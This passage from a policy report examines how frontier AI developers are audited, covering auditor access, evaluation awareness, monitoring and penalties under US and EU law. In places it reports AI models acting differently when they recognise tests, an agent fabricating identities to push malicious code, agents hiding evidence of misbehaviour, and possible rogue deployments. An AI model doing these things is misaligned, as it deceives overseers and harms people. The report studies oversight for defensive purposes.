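Interviews were particularly useful because the internal numbers were easy to misread. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration. An official who had demanded only documents might have found the figure of 12 without being able to ask staff how to interpret it.

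METR was also free to publish criticism of the company that had given it access, but it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it. A colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic has since widened the access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. Six METR staff now use company equipment and workspace, though Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Company equipment makes sense for security. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later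 probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But anyone testing for deliberate concealment would need equipment the company can't monitor.

### Other examinations since 2025

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down.

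The companies had no right to approve this report, and METR called that a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They could still redact information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR also admitted that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It said openly that it wanted to keep good relations with the companies.

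METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, on varying terms. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the redacted and unredacted drafts and other evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) used four criteria to check whether the redactions in a later report were justified. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

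In the most critical of these reviews, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had given inadequate evidence for its February 2026 claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because evidence from after the model's release supported it. Anthropic was expected to correct its public report, so a review of documents can still have some effect.

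OpenAI gave METR about four weeks with GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, but OpenAI had to approve what METR published. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning and helped METR judge that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. Sato, who works at METR, later listed the redactions, which included details of that checklist and some longer extracts of the reasoning. Sato said that none of them affected the conclusions.

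The clearest example of testing with safeguards off comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute had been testing the company's protections against biological misuse since May. The institute could use versions of the system with some protections disabled and read the reasoning of the program that monitors for misuse. It reported more than a dozen weaknesses. This is OpenAI's own account, but the access it describes is roughly what an auditor of Ostrel's filter would need.

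| Examination | Time | What the examiners could use | Control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute at OpenAI, 2025 | From May, with no fixed end | Versions with some safeguards off; the monitoring program's reasoning | OpenAI published its own account |
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | About four weeks | The model before release, with its reasoning; answers to a checklist | OpenAI had to approve the report |
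| Apollo Research on Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Less than two weeks before release | Two early versions | Apollo gave no formal assessment |
| METR at four companies, February to March 2026 | Four weeks | The best internal models, with raw reasoning; information on internal use | Companies could redact or leave, but not block the report |
| METR on Anthropic's monitoring, 2026 | Three weeks, one person | Part of the systems that monitor internal AI agents | METR published a summary |
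| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | Three weeks, two people | The system that monitors internal AI agents | METR published a summary |
| METR on Anthropic's acceleration, August to October 2026 | Eleven weeks | Internal data and interviews; no use of unreleased models | Anthropic could redact, and did so heavily |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Continuing | Internal tools, much as an employee has | Anthropic can require some redactions |

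Access has improved since early 2023, when ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI without access to the final version or permission to fine-tune the model. But the examinations that looked most deeply into company records weren't the ones with the most hands-on testing. METR used the internal models in the spring, then studied Anthropic's research data in the autumn without using the new models. A full audit would test models and examine records at the same time, because a surprising test result is often the best reason to open a particular file.

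With the embedded team's access, Ostrel's auditor might have found the missing six weeks. But even under that team's terms, the public might not have learned which customer's requests had gone unscreened.

### Whether the auditor has the right model

Even an auditor with good access may not be testing the system that people use. If she tests a model through an API, she can't see which model produces the responses. It may be an early version, a cheaper model, or the deployed model with different instructions and filters.

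In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, in a public contest where users compare chatbots. It came second. When the organisers tested the version Meta had released to the public, it came 32nd. Companies that host other developers' models can also serve customers something different from the model that was tested. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) tested 31 such services and found that 11 gave answers statistically different from those of the original Llama models. The most likely reason is that hosts compress models to save money. This is not fraud, but it means that a test of the original doesn't fully describe what customers get.

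A hash can prove that the auditor has the right file, but not that the company's servers run that file when a customer sends a request. To check that, the auditor could rerun a random sample of recorded requests on the verified model and compare its answers with the recorded ones. If the company had used a different model for 2 percent of requests, a sample of 150 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those requests. The same model can give slightly different answers on different chips, so the comparison has to tolerate small differences, and a nearly identical substitute might go undetected.

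She also needs to verify what surrounds the model, such as Ostrel's filter. The amount of computing available for each task matters too, since developers can give their internal agents far more of it than customers can afford. Test results from a small computing budget may be a poor guide to how the same model performs with a large one.

### Whether the model knows it is being tested

An AI model, unlike a factory, can sometimes tell when it is being inspected. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. For a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. The models were from early 2025, and newer ones are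 probably better at this.

Some models write that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13 percent of the conversations in one of its automated tests. In Apollo Research's tests the figure was 58 percent, compared with 22 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. The rate depends heavily on how realistic the test is, so none of these figures is a model's general rate. They also exclude cases in which a model recognised a test but didn't mention it.

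A model's ability to recognise tests matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 5 percent of certain situations, but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises 80 percent of tests. The auditor would see dangerous behaviour in 1 percent of tests, a fifth of the true rate. If the model recognised 98 percent of tests, the auditor would see it in 0.1 percent.

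There is some evidence that real models behave this way to a degree. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals it used to represent being tested. In January 2026, Apollo Research saw no serious misbehaviour in early tests of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could conclude little from the results without substantial further experiments. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

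Inspecting a model's internals can therefore help an auditor decide how far to trust a good test result. Making tests more realistic is another remedy, but it can affect people outside the test. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Anthropic's account, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during a UK AI Security Institute test to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute's investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm, but the maintainer hadn't volunteered to take part in an experiment.

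Records of real use avoid both problems because the model isn't being tested. An auditor can read a sample of ordinary conversations, or of the work AI agents have done inside the company, and check whether the model behaves as it did in tests. The sample must be large if the behaviour is rare, and customers' privacy limits what the auditor can read. In October 2026, METR warned in a summary in its *Updates* that AI agents had begun covering up evidence of misbehaviour, and it recommended protecting monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. Otherwise, an agent that can edit the logs could mislead the auditor even if everyone at the company is honest.

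Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection to the current enthusiasm for audits, which is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Good scores on behaviour tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Developers also don't make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could check. If she is right, auditors with full access still couldn't answer some of the most important questions. Full access would probably help researchers develop the missing methods, though, and it is already enough to answer simpler questions, such as whether a filter was on.

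### Changes after the audit

A developer can change a system the day after an audit. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI had tested the update beforehand, and some of its testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April. The product kept the same name throughout, so an audit report from early April would have seemed to cover the updated model.

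Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically once those no longer hold. This could work well for a claim such as "the filter screens every request", which would lapse on the day Ostrel's engineer switched the filter off. But somebody has to notice that an assumption has failed, so the company needs automatic checks that alert the auditor as well as its own staff.

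Changes can also make a system safer than it was when last audited. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses in the system as it stood on or before 21 July 2026. When METR published a summary in October, OpenAI said it had fixed the ones affecting systems in use, but METR hadn't verified this. A short return visit would establish whether the fixes worked, and audit contracts should include funding for one in advance.

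If METR is right about the pace of progress, findings about capabilities also go out of date about twice as fast as they used to. An auditor at Anthropic would have to test the models every six months to keep those findings as current as yearly tests once did. The rest of the audit would not need repeating that often, since findings about management last longer.

### Models that never leave the company

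All these problems are worse for a model that developers use only internally, because there is no public version to compare with the auditor's and there are no customers to notice when the model changes.

The public record can also be misleading about how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz argues that one could still have explained Anthropic's progress as a single jump followed by a return to the old pace if one looked only at released models. That explanation no longer fits when unreleased models are included, and the estimated rate of progress rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR could date the unreleased models because Anthropic told it when each became available to most employees. That date is easy to disclose and reveals little about how a model works, so a regulator could reasonably ask for it for every model in wide internal use.

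When a model is unreleased, evaluators also lack evidence from public use, which they rely on more than they may realise. METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had been on the market for months and nobody had reported that it could automate research in any important field. For an unreleased model, the auditor has to use records of what the company's own staff and agents have done with it instead, so the monitoring systems that METR attacked at Anthropic and OpenAI are very important.

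Tests before release come too late for these models, because a company may already have relied on one for months. METR designed its February exercise to examine whole companies at regular intervals, whatever they had released, and tentatively planned another for late 2026. Finding a model that a company hides would still require compute accounting. Anthropic decided to drop METR's check of how it divides its computing, which suggests that even a cooperative developer may be reluctant to allow such accounting.

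## What follows an audit: reports, orders and penalties

METR could publish its findings about Anthropic, but it couldn't order the company to change anything. A regulator's audit can lead to an order or a fine if the finding reaches an official who can impose one. Suppose an auditor has found the spring entry in Ostrel's change log and reported it as a breach of the company's safety framework.

### Who reads the report

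Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, the auditor gives her report to Ostrel, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If either office asks to see the report, Ostrel only has to show it the redacted version. Ostrel must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. The officials might learn that a safeguard had departed from the framework for a time, but not which safeguard or for how long.

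The auditor can't easily correct this. The Act protects employees who manage these risks if they report a danger or a violation to the state, but it has no such clause for auditors, and Ostrel may bind its auditor to confidentiality. The attorney general could sue Ostrel for redacting more than necessary, and might get the full report through the court, but would first have to suspect that the missing passages mattered. The Act exempts full copies from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected the state to receive them sometimes.

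The July FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives sets different rules for its yearly compliance audit and for an IVO's assessment. For the compliance audit, the bill entitles the Under Secretary and the Attorney General to a redacted report. But a separate clause requires a developer that redacts any publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The Under Secretary would therefore see the full report, while the Attorney General, who would have to sue Ostrel, would see only the redacted version.

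Ostrel's lawyers could argue that the specific clause on audit reports overrides the general one on redactions. They would probably lose, since Ostrel can obey both clauses, but one clear sentence in the bill would have prevented the dispute. The bill also lets developers redact details of their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which the Illinois Act doesn't list as a ground for redaction. Ostrel's filter is such a mechanism, so the public version of the report could leave out nearly everything about it.

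| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER IVO assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets the full report first | The developer | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time |
| What the regulator sees | A redacted copy | A redacted copy, and a full copy of anything the developer redacts | The full report, and the supporting material on request |
| What the attorney general sees | A redacted copy | A redacted copy | A redacted copy, and everything else on request |
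| Who can have a redaction reviewed | No procedure | No procedure in the bill | Federal officials and participating state attorneys general |

The IVO assessment works best because the regulator gets the report before the developer can edit it. If an official thinks the public version hides too much, the Under Secretary must review the redactions within 30 days. The bill has a weakness in that it doesn't list refusing to show officials the supporting material as a finable violation, but the Attorney General could still ask a court to order the developer to hand it over.

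Ostrel would have 14 days after the IVO's report to describe its response to the recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the response was enough. Ostrel would have to send that judgement to the Under Secretary by day 30, so the regulator would then know the problem, the proposed fix and an expert's opinion of the fix.

But no clause in the July bill directly requires the developer to make the repair. The Under Secretary's licensing rules would have to specify when corrective action is compulsory. Because Ostrel already commits a violation if it breaks its own framework, this gap matters much less for it than for a developer whose framework was weak to begin with.

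### What the Commission can order

The experts who evaluate a model work for the European Commission, so it doesn't have this problem with redactions. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can then require a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer based on documents alone, but it can order measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It therefore has a reason to do evaluations even when a company has already admitted an incident.

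Ostrel could avoid an order by offering to fix the problem. Before requesting measures, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, in which Ostrel might promise to have two engineers approve any change to the filter and to send an automatic alert to a senior manager. The Commission can make such commitments binding and end the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where a company can offer remedies without a formal finding that it broke the rules. A settlement would probably protect the public sooner than a contested case, though other developers would learn less from it about what the law requires.

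Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can reopen fine proceedings if a company breaks its commitments, if the measures don't work, if the company supplied misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The last ground is useful because a model may change every few weeks.

Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined for negligence, so Ostrel could face a fine even if its managers hadn't known about the filter.

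Christoph describes a lower limit of 1 percent for withholding information or refusing access to a model, but Article 101 has a single limit for all these breaches. If the limit for refusing access were 1 percent, Ostrel, with a turnover of €10 billion, would risk €100 million by refusing and €300 million if the Commission got in and found a serious breach, so it might sensibly refuse. A single limit removes most of that incentive, provided the Commission is willing to fine refusals heavily.

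### How long enforcement takes

The regulation sets no minimum notice for interim measures, such as a temporary ban on a model, so an order could follow within days of an alarming test result. A fine takes longer, because the developer must have at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

The process can take about two years, as it did in the Commission's case against X, formerly Twitter, which was the first to end in a fine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023, sent preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million in December 2025.

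| Stage | Shortest time under the AI Act | Time in the X case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening of proceedings to preliminary findings | Possibly the same day | About 7 months |
| Preliminary findings to fine | A little over 21 days | About 17 months |
| Total | About a month | Almost two years |
| Major models released meanwhile, at one every 110 days | None | Six |

The shortest timetable is unrealistic for a disputed case. The developer's outside advisers need time to read the file, and the Commission must deal with their requests for more documents. It must also consider the developer's answer, and a court could annul a decision that ignored a good argument. But even in a six-month case, the developer would have replaced the model under investigation before the case ended.

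A late order to withdraw a model may have no effect, because customers will already have moved to its successor. The Commission therefore has to rely on interim measures or quick commitments to deal with dangers in a particular model. It can take longer over faults in management, because a late fine can still lead the company to manage its next model better.

The regulator will rarely run out of time to impose a fine. It has five years from the end of a continuing breach, and each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The regulation sets no deadline for finishing a case.

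### The price of six weeks in America

In Illinois, the attorney general would have to sue Ostrel, and the penalty could be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that a developer can be penalised for breaking its own published framework as well as the statute's other rules. If Ostrel had stated publicly that the filter was always on, it could defend the statement as an honest and reasonable mistake, but that defence doesn't cover the broken promise itself.

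The FRONTIER Act also caps penalties at $1 million per violation but counts each day as a separate violation. Six weeks of noncompliance could therefore cost up to $42 million.

| Law | Who imposes the penalty | Most that Ostrel could pay for the six weeks | Approximate share of a year's turnover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois Act | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million for a first violation | 0.01% |
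| FRONTIER Act, July version | A court, if the federal or a participating state attorney general sues | $42 million | 0.4% |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | €300 million | 3% |

The table assumes that Ostrel has a turnover of €10 billion and that the lapse counts as one breach, or as one breach a day under the federal bill. A $1 million penalty could hardly deter a company of that size, even if every audit found every breach. California's limit is also $1 million, and New York's limits match those of Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins. An Illinois finding would probably affect the company mainly through publicity, so the redactions matter more than the fine.

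A court could also order a developer to obey the FRONTIER Act's reporting and verification rules, including the requirement that the developer follow its own framework. Such an order might do more than a fine, because Ostrel would face a judge if the filter stopped running again. The Illinois Act provides only for civil penalties.

### Powers to stop a model

The July FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even one used only internally. An IVO that found such a risk would have had to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then have issued a provisional order, effective when the developer received it and lasting up to 45 days. A final order could have followed, lasting 90 days and renewable if the danger continued. Anyone who broke an order could have faced a civil penalty of $10 million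 a day and, if they did so wilfully, up to ten years in prison.

The Secretary could have used these orders to restrict particular customers or uses, or to allow a model to run only while specified safeguards were working, without shutting down a whole product. If an IVO had found Ostrel's filter off in April, and the danger was serious enough, the Secretary could have stopped service only to the unfiltered customer. By November the filter was back on, so an emergency order would have been hard to justify, but the rules on who could switch the filter off would still have needed fixing.

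Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a narrower power. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A clear list makes orders more predictable and harder to misuse, but it also prevents the government from stopping an equally deadly, unforeseen risk that was left off the list.

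The newer bills give the regulator more power at an earlier stage. Under the MONITOR Act, it could refuse to approve a release even without showing that disaster was imminent. If Ostrel wanted to sell a new model, the regulator could withhold approval until Ostrel had fixed its procedures for the old one.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency halting power would take effect well before most of its other measures. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait for those measures the bill's biggest problem. During that time, the government could stop a model but wouldn't have evaluators inside the company who might tell it when to do so. It would have to rely on voluntary tests, incident reports and leaks.

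A developer also needs a way to carry out the order. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a July bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. An auditor could check beforehand whether the shutdown procedure works, including on copies of the model running in other companies' data centres.

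### Would a regulator use these powers?

Legal powers don't help much if nobody has time to read the reports. Christoph notes that the team that first enforced the Digital Services Act had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience with competition cases. That team still took almost two years to fine X. A contested case against a frontier developer could occupy much of the AI Office's small unit, which gives the office another reason to accept commitments.

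CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, lacks secure funding. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reported in June that the centre had no money without congressional approval, and that a draft bill would allocate $300 million over three years. That averages $100 million a year, about ten times what its predecessor could spend in 2024.

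The July FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, left out the $300 million. Its only fees would have covered the cost of registering developers. The Under Secretary's other work would have needed separate funding, which Congress might not have provided.

Illinois has a better solution to the funding problem. Its emergency management agency must charge large developers for the cost of administering the Act, with any shortfall added to the next year's bill. The agency's lack of expertise is a harder problem. It mostly prepares for disasters, but it will have to judge the safety of frontier models from reports with the technical details removed. The people best able to explain a report to its officials will be the developer's employees and the auditor the developer pays.

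Companies also help write the rules that govern them. Anthropic's draft is one example. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses another, a blueprint that OpenAI published in June, in the same week that its chief executive met congressional leaders. OpenAI proposed a stronger CAISI and federal rules that would be based on state laws and override them. Much of this may be good policy, and legislators need advice from people who understand the technology, but a legislature without its own experts may not notice which powers a company's draft leaves out.

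Even a regulator with enough experts may hesitate to act. The NRC let Davis-Besse keep running partly because its staff wanted proof of danger before they would order a shutdown. An AI regulator would also have to consider the customers who depend on a model and, in Europe, the reaction of the American government. In December 2025, the same month as the fine against X, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. A European official considering a recall of an American model could reasonably expect a diplomatic dispute.

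The Commission could make its decisions easier to defend by settling in advance which test results lead to which measures. Any pressure would then be over a general rule, before anyone knew which company it would hurt. But developers would also learn which scores to avoid, so the rule should let the Commission act on unanticipated evidence too.

### Punishing and favouring developers

A government that dislikes a company can also be too eager to act against it. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The department used an "is-informed letter", which tells an individual company that it needs a licence.

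There may have been a good reason for the letter. But the UK AI Security Institute had found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's protections in 2025, so a weakness alone doesn't explain why a particular developer gets such a letter. The department doesn't have to publish these letters, and American law exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the department has treated competitors alike.

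The emergency procedure in the July FRONTIER Act has much better safeguards. The Secretary would have to set out the facts and reasons for a final order in writing. Congressional committees would get a copy within three days and, twice a year, a report on how the power was used. The developer could have a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. It could then challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

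Two gaps remain. The Secretary must apply any published methods for assessing the risk but doesn't have to publish any, so a Secretary who wants more discretion has a reason not to. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. If a provisional order stopped all of Ostrel's sales for 45 days, Ostrel would lose about €1.2 billion in turnover, four times the largest fine it could face in Europe for the six weeks. Delaying judicial review makes sense when a model might help to kill thousands of people within days, but it would also help a Secretary who wanted to disrupt a competitor's launch.

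The bill's power to order extra audits has fewer protections. The Under Secretary would need one of the listed purposes, but wouldn't have to give written reasons or tell Congress. An audit does less damage than a shutdown, so requiring a hearing beforehand would be excessive. But a short written explanation would take little work, and a court could review it if one developer received five orders in a year while its competitors received none.

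The European Commission must give reasons for its decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The implementing regulation doesn't contain criteria for choosing which developer to evaluate. Publishing criteria such as the number of users, recent incidents and the time since the last evaluation would make an odd choice easier to spot, without binding the Commission to a fixed schedule.

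American tax law protects more directly against political interference. Since 1998 it has been a crime for the president, the vice president or their staff to ask the tax authority to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. An AI law could copy this rule, with an exception for passing on evidence of a real danger through a recorded channel. Banning requests to stop an audit is as important as banning requests to start one, because an administration may want to protect a company it regards as a national asset.

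Courts offer little protection against that kind of favour. A company that receives an order has good reason to challenge it, but when a regulator leaves a company alone, usually nobody has grounds to sue. The US Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The legislature is therefore the main check, and it needs to know when officials did nothing.

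Neither American text clearly provides for this. From 2029 the Illinois agency must report each year to the legislature on safety incidents, in anonymous and aggregated form, but it doesn't have to say what audits found or what the state did about them. The FRONTIER Act's twice-yearly report would list the Secretary's orders but not necessarily the IVO warnings that led to no order. Congress could require the Secretary to report every such warning and why no action was taken, in a classified annex if necessary.
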